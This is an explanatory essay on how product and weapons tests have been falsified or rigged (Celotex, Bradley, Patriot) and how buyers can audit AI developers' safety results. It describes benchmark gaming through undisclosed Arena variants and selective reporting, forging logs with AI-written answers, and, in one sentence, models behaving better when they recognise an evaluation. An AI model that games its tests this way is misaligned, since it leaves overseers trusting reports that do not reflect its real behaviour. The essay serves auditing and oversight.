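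In 2005, a large section of wall containing insulation from Kingspan, a rival manufacturer, passed a fire test. Kingspan changed the product the next year, and walls containing the new version failed four such tests in 2007 and 2008. One employee described the first failure as a "raging inferno". Kingspan kept using the 2005 result to sell the new product. Grenfell Tower contained little of it, but the inquiry found that Kingspan's conduct encouraged others in the industry.

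Celotex wanted a share of Kingspan's market. Its first test wall, in February 2014, failed after 26 minutes. For the second attempt, in May, Celotex added fireproof boards near the temperature sensors that would decide the result, and hid them behind thinner cladding so that the surface would stay nearly level. The wall passed. The inquiry concluded that the technician in charge, who worked for the testing laboratory BRE, knew about the boards and deliberately left them out of his report, which he denied. Celotex gave BRE a false reason for removing a photograph that clearly showed the boards. BRE kept the photograph, but two BRE reviewers approved the report without asking what the white layer in it was.

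LABC, which represents local building inspectors in England and Wales, also certified the Celotex insulation. Its assessor drafted the approval in June 2014, using wording Celotex had suggested, before anyone at LABC had seen the laboratory's classification of the wall. The final certificate implied that builders could use the insulation on tall buildings generally, although the test covered only one design of wall.

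The Grenfell inquiry had no power to convict or fine anyone, and the police investigated separately. Sapa had to falsify thousands of results because each covered only one batch of metal, whereas one misleading certificate at Grenfell could cover every panel of its type for years.

### How the frauds lasted

Some of these frauds grew out of ordinary practices. Balius's written instructions for altering results began as a guide to correcting typing errors. Celotex's project manager originally wanted to test a realistic wall, and the company added the hidden boards only after a realistic one had failed. The Bradken records do not show how Thomas's fraud began.

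At Sapa and Bradken, the person falsifying results was also in charge of checking them, so an employee who followed the usual rules would have complained to the culprit. At Celotex, a presentation for senior managers openly listed the fireproof boards, but the product manager later prepared a version that left them out. An auditor should therefore talk to the technicians without their supervisor present.

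Customers mostly trusted the certificates. NASA's director of launch services, Jim Norman, said the agency could not retest every component, so it paid suppliers to test and certify some of them. LABC advertised its certificate as a "fast track" because local inspectors would not need to repeat the assessment. Each customer can sensibly save the cost of a second test, but if they all do so, the supplier can expect that nobody will check its results.

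### Retesting and raw records

The most direct check is to test the product again. A tensile test destroys the sample, so the contract should require the supplier to keep a second piece from each batch, and the buyer should choose at random which pieces to retest. A few retests are enough to expose widespread fraud. If half the batches are bad, as at Bradken, five random retests have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of including at least one bad batch. If only one batch in a hundred is bad, the buyer needs about 300 retests for a 95% chance.

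One failed retest does not prove fraud. Metal varies from place to place, and two machines can give slightly different readings, so a batch that narrowly passed an honest test may fail the next one. The buyer can learn more by comparing each retest with the figure on the certificate. If the original figures are honest, the retests should come out higher about as often as lower. If 17 out of 20 come out lower, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce a result that lopsided only about once in 800 tries. However, a supplier that retests failed batches and certifies the ones that pass, which the standards may allow, will report figures that are slightly too high on average. The buyer should find out whether the supplier did this before accusing anyone.

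The buyer should also ask for raw records, meaning the original forms, the machine's own data and the history of changes to each entry. Sapa's black-and-white scans are a good reason to insist on originals. A computer system doesn't solve the problem by itself. Sapa's quality manager assumed it would, but Balius altered the numbers in the software. The company has since spent over $11 million on machines that automate the test to prevent manual alterations, according to Hydro's *Update testing practices*. It would also help if the software kept every old value and recorded who changed it and why.

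Honest laboratories correct mistakes too, so a changed entry is weak evidence of fraud on its own. But typing errors should make metal look too weak about as often as too strong. If nearly all the corrections turn a fail into a pass, either someone is altering results or the staff only look for errors when they dislike the result, as the dose assistant's team did.

Raw records of one test won't reveal another that the supplier has hidden. The buyer should therefore ask the laboratory directly for a complete list of the supplier's tests, with the supplier's permission written into the contract. Such a list would have included Arconic's failed cassette test and the first wall Celotex had tested. The buyer can also compare photographs and delivery notes with the description of what the laboratory tested. At BRE, a delivery note recorded the thinner cladding that the final report left out.

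### Signs in the numbers

Statistical checks cost much less than retesting, and a buyer can run them on certificates it already has. They are good for deciding which batches to retest, but weak as proof of fraud.

Repeated values are suspicious because copying an old result is easier than inventing a new one, but a few repeats can occur by chance. Suppose a certificate gives two strength figures, each with 20 equally likely values, and a stretch figure with eight. There are then 20 × 20 × 8 = 3,200 possible combinations, so two particular certificates have a 1 in 3,200 chance of matching. But a hundred certificates make 4,950 pairs, so the buyer should expect one or two matches even from an honest supplier. Five identical certificates would be suspicious, unless the supplier had split one batch between several orders and correctly reported the same test for each.

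Invented results also tend to be too uniform, because people who make up numbers often stay close to a typical value. To check this, the buyer needs to know how much the testing machine's readings vary when it tests practically identical samples. A careful manufacturer can make its metal more consistent, but that will not reduce the machine's variation. If the supplier's results vary less than the machine's readings do, someone may have invented them, or the supplier may be reporting averages. The average of four tests varies only half as much as a single test.

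People who alter a failing number often raise it just enough to pass. The Soviet managers did something similar when they claimed 100.9 percent of the plan, and pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported many readings just under the legal limit. Suppose a metal must reach a strength of 240, and an honest laboratory would get about 30 results just below that mark and 30 just above. A buyer who sees 4 below and 56 above should suspect that someone has raised about 26 failing results.

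A manufacturer's results may cluster just above the pass mark for an honest reason: stronger metal can cost more, so the company may aim only slightly above the minimum. Natural variation should then also produce many results just below the mark, so their absence is more suspicious than the cluster above it. Scrapping bad batches would explain why failing results are missing from the certificates, and honest retesting could move some batches across the pass mark. Investigators can distinguish these explanations from fraud by getting the first result for every sample, including those the supplier scrapped. Retesting and scrapping don't change first results, so without fraud these should run smoothly across the pass mark.

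None of these signs would have exposed Celotex, because its sensors recorded real temperatures on a real wall. The company was dishonest in how it built the wall and in what it told customers about it.

### Checking an AI developer's results

An AI developer can keep better evidence than a foundry, because a test doesn't use up the model. The equivalent of the original test form is a full log, which should record the exact wording of each question, the model's complete answer, the settings, the time, the score, and who or what gave the score. It should cover every run, including failed runs and runs on unreleased versions. In the dose assistant case, where a manager marked 180 unasked questions as safe, an auditor who opened the log would find 180 missing answers.

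The manager could fill the gap in minutes by having an AI write 180 plausible answers. A log is therefore probably easier to forge than a stack of paper forms, and a buyer should not rely on logs that nobody has checked against the model.

To make that check possible, the developer has to keep the version it tested. Companies often update a model without changing its name, so the version a customer uses in June may differ from the one that passed in March. The developer can compute a short code from the model's file and publish it with the test results. If anyone alters the file, the code computed from it will almost certainly change. The developer should also save the instructions, filters and settings used with the model, since changing these can change the answers. Customers who use the model over the internet cannot inspect its file, but an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor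 who works inside the company with some of the access its employees have, could do it for them.

The outsider then reruns a random selection of the questions. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the wording will differ between runs even if the developer reported its results honestly. The outsider should therefore compare how often the model fails. If a developer reports that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests, but it refuses only 180 out of 200 (90%) in the rerun, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The outsider should first rule out a different setting or a stricter scorer, then ask the developer what happened.

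Rare failures take more questions to find. If the dose assistant gives a dangerous answer to 0.4% of questions, an outsider must ask about 750 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The computing might cost a few tens of dollars. A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each answer would need 25 hours, still a tiny fraction of the Navy's 50,000 hours of engineering work.

Some AI tests cost much more to repeat. To find out whether a model helps beginners carry out dangerous laboratory work, researchers may have to recruit people, give some of them the model and watch them for weeks. Repeating the study would require new participants. Even without repeating it, an outsider can read the original participants' conversations with the model and interview a few of those participants, selecting them without the company's help.

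## Checking whether the test could be failed: American weapons programmes

An auditor who reads every log and reruns every question can still miss that a test was too easy to fail, as Celotex's second fire test was. Such tests are unusually well documented in American weapons programmes because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated many of them.

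In the American armed forces, a programme office manages the development and purchase of each major weapon. Its officers work alongside the manufacturer for years, and a bad test result can lead Congress to cut funding or end the programme. In the early 1980s, these offices had a lot of influence over how their own weapons were tested.

### The Bradley's armour

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle is lightly armoured and carries infantry into battle alongside tanks. It also carries fuel, cannon shells and anti-tank missiles, which can burn or explode if something pierces the hull. James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the Secretary of Defense's staff, wanted to know what would then happen to the soldiers inside. He proposed loading a Bradley with fuel and live ammunition, as it would be in combat, and firing Soviet anti-tank weapons at it.

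The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory preferred smaller tests on parts of the Bradley to supply data for a computer model. Its engineers already knew that a large anti-tank missile would go through the vehicle, and thought it wasteful to wreck an expensive one to prove it. Burton didn't trust the model to predict fires and explosions, and suspected the Army of avoiding an embarrassing result. In his 1993 memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*, he accuses the testers of filling fuel tanks with water and using Romanian rockets with weaker warheads than the Soviet ones.

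The GAO's auditors agreed with much of his complaint. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) found that the first phase of firing did not realistically show how vulnerable the vehicle was or what casualties were likely. The Army had collected too little information, used only some of what it had, and left expected casualties out of its report. It had also set test conditions that made the Bradley look less vulnerable. For example, the Army avoided shots that could have hit the stored ammunition directly, according to a Los Angeles Times opinion article citing the GAO's work, *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle*.

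Testers can determine a test's result in advance by choosing where to aim. Suppose that ammunition lies behind 15% of the area an enemy might hit. Ten shots at random points would have an 80% chance (1 − 0.85^10) of striking the ammunition at least once. If the testers aim all ten shots elsewhere, none will strike it, however powerful the weapon, and they can truthfully report that the vehicle survived ten hits without its ammunition exploding.

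Burton and several Army generals testified to a House subcommittee on 28 January 1986, according to the record reposted in *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023). The Army also argued that teams of Bradleys and modern tanks could beat opposing forces. The Los Angeles Times article objected that this claim rested on troop training exercises, which did not measure how well the vehicles performed. Even if the Army was right, Bradleys could help win battles while more of their passengers died than necessary.

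In March 1986 the Army began a second phase of firing, then suspended it because of a disagreement with the Defense Department, as the GAO reported that November. Congress then ordered further tests in the defence act for 1987. The Army later gave the Bradley thicker armour and liners to catch flying metal, and moved some of the ammunition.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft weapon with two 40-millimetre guns and a radar mounted on an old tank chassis. The Army wanted it quickly, to protect its tanks from Soviet helicopters, and expected few surprises because the main parts already existed. It therefore adopted what GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) calls an accelerated acquisition strategy, in which production started before testing had finished.

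An earlier report, GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability*, warned that the Army had cancelled the government's own reliability tests. The manufacturer and the project manager jointly directed some of the remaining tests, and the Army's independent testers would not test reliability until the first production guns were ready. The auditors took the cancellation as a sign that the prototype still had serious faults. By the time independent testers could confirm this, the Army would own guns it might have to scrap.

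The gun did badly in some demonstrations too. According to the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, when its radar could not find a hovering drone helicopter, testers attached four metal reflectors to the drone.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme in August 1985, after it had cost about $1.8 billion. More realistic tests that year had persuaded him that the gun was only marginally better than what the Army already had. Its defenders replied that it met much of its specification, and that the threat had changed because newer Soviet helicopters could attack from beyond its range. They may have been right about the specification, but the gun would still not have protected the tanks. Operational testing, in which typical users try a weapon under realistic conditions, exists to catch this kind of failure, which a developer's demonstration can easily miss.

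### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In 1983 and 1984 the Army fired four experimental interceptors at dummy nuclear warheads over the Pacific. Each interceptor was meant to steer towards the warhead's heat and hit it directly. The first three missed and the fourth hit its target. In 1993 former officials, speaking anonymously, told the *New York Times* that the Army had rigged the fourth test to frighten the Soviet Union and had also misled Congress. Caspar Weinberger, who was defence secretary at the time of the tests, denied deceiving Congress.

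GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirms that there was a plan to deceive Soviet observers, but says it applied to the first two tests. If the interceptor passed close enough to the target, an explosive charge would destroy the target to make it look like a hit. The plan did not affect either outcome, since both interceptors plainly missed. The investigators found no evidence that the Defense Department had deceived Congress in reporting the fourth test as a success.

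However, the GAO also investigated whether the target and the heat it gave off were appropriate for the demonstration. Newspapers, citing its findings, reported that the Army had warmed the fourth dummy warhead before launch and turned it side-on, which made it easier for the interceptor to detect. So the strongest allegation seems to have been false, but the target was still easier than one an enemy would send.

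An easy target is reasonable in an early experiment, when engineers need to know whether the guidance works at all. But the hit is misleading if officials present it as evidence that a defence would stop a real attack. Some members of Congress worried about this because the government had since spent $30 billion on missile defence.

### Patriot missiles in the Gulf War

In the 1991 Gulf War, American crews fired Patriot missiles at the Scud missiles Iraq launched at Israel and Saudi Arabia. President George H. W. Bush said during the war that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths. Most listeners had presumably taken the word to mean that the Scud was destroyed.

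By 1992 the Patriot's project manager was claiming success against 70 percent of Scuds. GAO officials told Congress that April, in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), that the two main documents he cited did not support the figure. Nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related organisations had produced the Army's assessment. Hildreth (1992), of the Congressional Research Service, also reviewed the assessment and raised concerns about the sources, completeness and consistency of the data.

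In September, another GAO report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), sorted the engagements by the strength of the evidence. In about 9 percent there was strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed its target, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the Patriot had come close to the Scud. The Army had not collected the data needed to settle most engagements, so an engagement without evidence may have been a hit or a miss. These figures are therefore not the Patriot's success rate, although they are sometimes quoted that way.

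Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, argued that Patriots had not destroyed any Scud warheads, relying heavily on 140 videos from television crews. Experts from universities, industry and government told the GAO that the videos were unreliable for judging this, because they did not show depth and the image quality was poor. Postol was right to distrust the Army's figure, but his evidence could not establish the correct figure.

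Scuds also often broke up in flight on their own, and some that no Patriot had engaged landed with warheads that failed to explode. When a Patriot had been fired at a Scud that did the same, officials could cite this as evidence of a kill. A fairer analysis would have compared the Scuds that Patriots engaged to the ones they did not.

On 25 February 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the Patriot battery's failure to intercept it to a small timing error in the software, which grew the longer the system ran. After more than 100 hours the error was about a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels over half a kilometre, so the system looked for it in the wrong place. A test lasting a few hours could hardly have exposed this fault, even if everyone running it was honest. The Army had learned of some loss of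 accuracy from Israeli data two weeks before the attack.

### Ways to arrange a pass

The same few techniques recur in these programmes and in others that the GAO examined. Most of them also have innocent uses, so an auditor who finds one should ask for an explanation before calling it falsification.

- **Easier targets:** The testers put reflectors on a drone or warm a warhead. This is fine at the start of a programme, but somebody should later run the harder version.
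- **Favourable conditions:** The testers aim away from the ammunition, or switch the system off before a slow fault can appear. Sometimes the proper equipment just isn't ready. A tally by the GAO contains 27 cases of limited or missing test resources. The F/A-18 aircraft, for instance, lacked radar warning receivers and other defences, so nobody could measure how much they would help it survive.
- **Redefined success:** A "hit" becomes an "intercept", or testers count only the part of a trial that went well. The Missile Defense Agency once gave Congress a success rate for the "endgame", the last stage of an interception. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Assessment of the MDA's 'Endgame Success' Argument* points out that including earlier failures reduced the rate for one class of interceptors to 41 percent.
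- **Failures reclassified as "no test":** Officials decide afterwards that a failed trial did not count.
- **Production approved before the results arrive:** A bad result then comes too late to prevent the purchase, and admitting it means admitting that money has been wasted.

A ruling of "no test" deserves the most suspicion, because it sounds like a technicality. It is sometimes justified. If the target missile breaks up on launch, we learn nothing about the interceptor from the trial. But an interceptor that hits half the time and needs two hits out of three to pass has a 50% chance of passing. If officials may void one miss and fire again, the chance rises to 69%, and if they may void two, to 81%. They can find some irregularity in almost any trial, and are much more likely to look for one after a miss. The decision should therefore belong to someone who has seen the records of the target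 and the range but doesn't yet know whether the interceptor hit.

Vague wording can have a similar effect to redefining success. *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that GAO auditors criticised contractors for describing a missile-defence test in favourable, subjective terms open to different interpretations. A buyer can't easily show that such a description is false, because it does not commit the contractor to a particular result.

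### The independent test office

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after trouble with weapons such as the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5. The first director took office in 1985, in time for the last tests of the Sergeant York.

A separate test organisation in each armed service usually runs the tests, with ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots operating the weapon. The director's office approves the plan, sends staff to watch, analyses the data and reports whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law requires this report before a major weapon enters full production, although the services can buy a limited number earlier.

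The live-fire law, which Congress passed in 1986, deals with the problem Burton raised. Before a major vehicle or other system that protects its crew enters full production, testers must equip one for combat, with fuel and ammunition aboard, and fire at it with weapons it is likely to face. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must tell Congress and explain how the department will judge the system's vulnerability instead.

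The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so a programme manager cannot edit the findings. To be independent of the programme office, the testing office also needs its own access to the raw data, analysts who understand radar or submarines well enough to notice a missing test condition, and officials senior enough to argue with generals. The director has no veto, so the department can still buy a weapon that did badly, but it has to do so with an unfavourable report on record.

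Some evidence suggests that the system improved weapons. The Bradley got better protection after Congress forced more realistic tests, and Weinberger stopped buying a poor gun. But these are selected cases, and we can't know what would have happened over the last forty years without the office. Finding a fault also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. In its 2004 review of missile defence, the GAO concluded that most of the test office's recommendations still mattered after the Missile Defense Agency had revised its test programme. I think there is strong evidence that independent testing finds defects, but weaker evidence that it has left the whole force better equipped.

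### The case against more testing

Operational tests take months and use up expensive equipment while soldiers wait for the new weapon. An enemy may have changed its tactics before the final report appears. Amy Henninger, who became director of the test office in March 2026, argued for speed in her opening statement to the Senate. She said that operational testing should "accelerate advantage" as well as validate programmes, and that troops "do not need perfection" but do need to know where their equipment works and where it doesn't. She also promised that testing would stay independent and rigorous.

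Faults in a weapon often cause delays that critics blame on testing. If a test reveals that a radar doesn't work, the months of repair are due to the fault, not the test. When the GAO examined disputes between the test office and the armed services in 2015, it found few serious ones, and only limited increases in cost and delay. Some tests surely duplicate others, though, and a programme can save time without making its tests easier. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends updating the department's test policies to support faster delivery, for instance by involving testers early, when a design is still cheap to change.

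### The 2025 cut

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 94 people before, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth justified the cut by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reports that he expected to save more than $300 million a year. At that rate, another failure as expensive as the Sergeant York would cancel out six years of savings, even before adjusting for inflation.

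GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons besides the staff cut. A military service may still test its programmes after they leave the list, but the director's staff no longer oversee them.

The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but the GAO concluded that it had reduced the office's capacity to oversee even the shorter list. Staff said they had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. They had a reason to describe the effects as bad, because their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but other evidence supports their account. The order also stopped work on a support contract, and for about two months the office had trouble accessing its test data.

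Another gap is that the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid realistic tests.

At the end of July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The department called this a security measure, but the files were still on the same website on 17 August, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has since published copies. Removing the links while leaving the files online seems unlikely to protect a secret. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth asking him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They also pointed out that the 2026 defence act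 requires him to request enough money for the director to do the job.

### Who tests military AI

No single office tests all the AI that the American military uses. The developer tests its model before selling it. A separate Pentagon office handles developmental testing, in which engineers check a system while they are still building it. The office's page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems and that the methods are still emerging. The Pentagon's chief AI office has its own project, Ender's Foundry, to speed up simulation and testing, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The director of operational testing can examine AI in weapons on the oversight list, but has far fewer staff than before.

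Another Pentagon office has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that it had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026. Meanwhile, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in combat during Operation Epic Fury, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

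Heidy Khlaaf is an AI safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she argued that proper tests usually take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed in four contracts with AI developers. A test of a gun stays useful for years because the gun hardly changes, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. Testers therefore need realistic trials that they can repeat quickly on each new version. Without them, a commander has to rely largely on the developer's own tests, which may have involved tasks nothing like his own.

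### What would have stopped the release

Anyone relying on an AI safety test should ask the developer which result would have stopped the release, and whether someone wrote that down before the test began. "We would have reviewed the findings carefully" is an inadequate answer because it is compatible with almost any result. For the dose assistant, a good answer might be that two pharmacists would score 500 questions drawn at random from real hospital use, and that a single dangerous answer would stop the launch. The written record should also include which trials the company may void, who decides, and whether a second attempt needs new questions. It needs a date that an outsider can check, because developers sometimes change their thresholds later.

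A test can be almost impossible to fail even when its pass rule is written down. The unsafe dose assistant has a 13% chance of passing if the company allows no dangerous answers in 500 questions. If the company allows up to five, the chance rises to about 98%, and the company can still honestly say that it set the rule in advance and followed it. A buyer who can't do this calculation can ask the developer to run the same test on a version known to be unsafe. If that version passes too, passing the test is not evidence of safety.

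## Reading an AI developer's test report

Most buyers of an AI model have only its system card and perhaps its score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. A reader with no technical training can still ask five questions about them. The first should be which model the developer tested, because the other answers hardly matter if it was not the one on sale.

Several of the best documented cases are about how capable or popular a model is, not how safe it is, probably because outsiders can watch a public leaderboard, while developers run most safety tests in private. The same tricks would work on safety tests too.

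### Was the tested model the released one?

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public leaderboard. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the score put Maverick ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

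Testers then noticed that Meta had entered a different version of Maverick in the Arena from the one people could download. The Arena version was tuned for conversation and named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". When reporters asked, Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions. The Arena's rules did not forbid custom versions, and the name included the word "experimental", but Heise notes that Meta never pointed out that the score did not apply to the free model. LMArena complained that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers themselves, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

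Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, publicly denied rumours that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions that researchers hold back for grading a finished model. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* quotes him as calling this "simply not true". He attributed the uneven quality that users had noticed to early problems in the software running the model. He may well be right about the training, but his denial did not cover the separate Arena version. Readers can spot such gaps by comparing a denial with the exact accusation.

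Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in January 2026. He told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, and that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This is a serious admission from someone so senior, but LeCun was leaving on bad terms. He has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. Only Meta's test logs could confirm that the practice went beyond the Arena.

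Real people voted for the model that scored 1417 on Arena, but a customer who chose Maverick because of that score got a different model. Whether Meta falsified the result depends on whether its staff expected readers to think that the downloadable model had earned the score.

A safety test can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the company behind the dose assistant has a cautious version, which refuses to answer whenever it is unsure, and a talkative version, which nurses prefer. It reports the cautious version's safety score and the talkative version's usefulness score. Both figures are accurate, but neither version is both that safe and that useful.

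A developer should sometimes test a different version of a model from the one it releases. Testers need a version that doesn't refuse requests if they want to find out what a criminal could do after getting round the model's refusals. They still need the product itself, with the filters and settings that customers will have, to measure how often it refuses. A good system card therefore identifies the version behind every number and explains any difference from the product.

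### Did the developer report every attempt?

Three weeks after the Llama 4 release, Singh, Nan and colleagues criticised the Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) for letting developers enter several unreleased versions of a model under disguised names and publish the score of only one. They examined records of two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find the disguised entries, they also collected contests from the site in the first three months of 2025. They traced 27 private versions to Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten to Google, but found none from university laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

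Entering many versions helps a developer because an Arena score is an estimate. A model that scores 100 points more than another should win about 64% of their contests, but a lucky run of votes can raise a score by 10 or 20 points. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way. Even if every vote is honest, the best of the 27 will score about 20 points above the model's true level on average.

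Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit ordinary noise when it can publish the higher score. LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is better. Singh and colleagues give two simulated gains, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 from 20. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assume. Its own estimate was about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000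 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in. This seems much nearer the truth for identical copies. If the versions really differ, the gain may be larger, but part of it is then a real improvement, at least at pleasing the Arena's voters.

LMArena also replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. In an earlier reply, it had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. But as Willison pointed out, the developer can look at all the scores before deciding which model to release.

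Fresh votes are a good way to correct lucky scores on a leaderboard, but nothing similar corrects a lucky result in a system card, because the developer typically runs the safety test before release and then publishes the result. So even if LMArena is right that selection hardly affects its leaderboard, selection could matter more in safety testing.

Training on similar questions can also raise a score. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained with none won 23.5% of contests on a related benchmark, ArenaHard. The version whose training mixture was 70% Arena data won 49.9%, though it gained little on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result does not carry over to votes by real people, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. That may be true, but many safety tests also use a few hundred fixed questions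 and an AI judge, so training on similar questions may raise those scores too.

Singh and colleagues propose that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer may test at once. A system card could similarly list every version and every run in an appendix. The reader should then check which result the developer put in the summary. For a test of dangerous abilities, it should usually be the highest, since a criminal needs only one method that works. If nine ways of prompting a model succeed on 5% of tasks and a tenth succeeds on 60%, the average is only 10.5%, but people will share the tenth way online.

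### Does the amount of testing support the number?

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses AI to draft summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement that the AI generates. At least four major Texas hospitals used the company's products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

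After an investigation, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024 over allegations that the company had made false and misleading statements (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). Healthcare Dive reports that his office considered the advertised rates "likely inaccurate". The settlement did not establish the true rate, and Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by its figure and stressed that this was not a financial settlement. According to the HIPAA Journal and *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, Pieces must for five years either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have a third-party auditor substantiate them.

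A hospital can work out how much testing such a claim requires without settling that dispute. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, we can rule out any rate that would have made the run very unlikely, and statisticians usually set the threshold at a 5% chance. The highest rate we can't rule out is therefore the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

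By the rule of three, zero failures in *n* trials supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, and nothing stronger. Five hundred clean answers from the dose assistant support a rate below 0.6%, so an assistant that fails 0.4% of the time could easily pass. A claim of "under 1 in 100,000" needs about 300,000 clean trials. If the testers find one failure, they need about 474,000 trials in total, and if they find two, about 630,000.

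Somebody also has to compare the summary from each trial with the patient's record. At two minutes each, 300,000 summaries would take a clinician 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but generating a summary does not test it. A buyer should ask how many summaries people checked against the records, and how many planted errors they caught. Checkers who miss half of all errors need to examine twice as many summaries. An AI checker is cheaper, but it also misses errors. Doctors' complaints are not an adequate substitute, because a doctor who reads the summary to save time may never open the full record.

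The meaning of an error rate also depends on its unit. Suppose a hospital produces 500 summaries a day, each containing 20 statements. One severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries, so the hospital would have one every ten days on average. At one per 100,000 summaries, it would have one less than every six months. This difference makes the Texas requirement to explain the metric useful.

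The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A developer that asks 300 questions a thousand times each has 300,000 answers but has learned about only 300 questions. The rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves better during tests, more trials will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

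### Did the pass mark move?

A model can also pass because the developer has changed its safety framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

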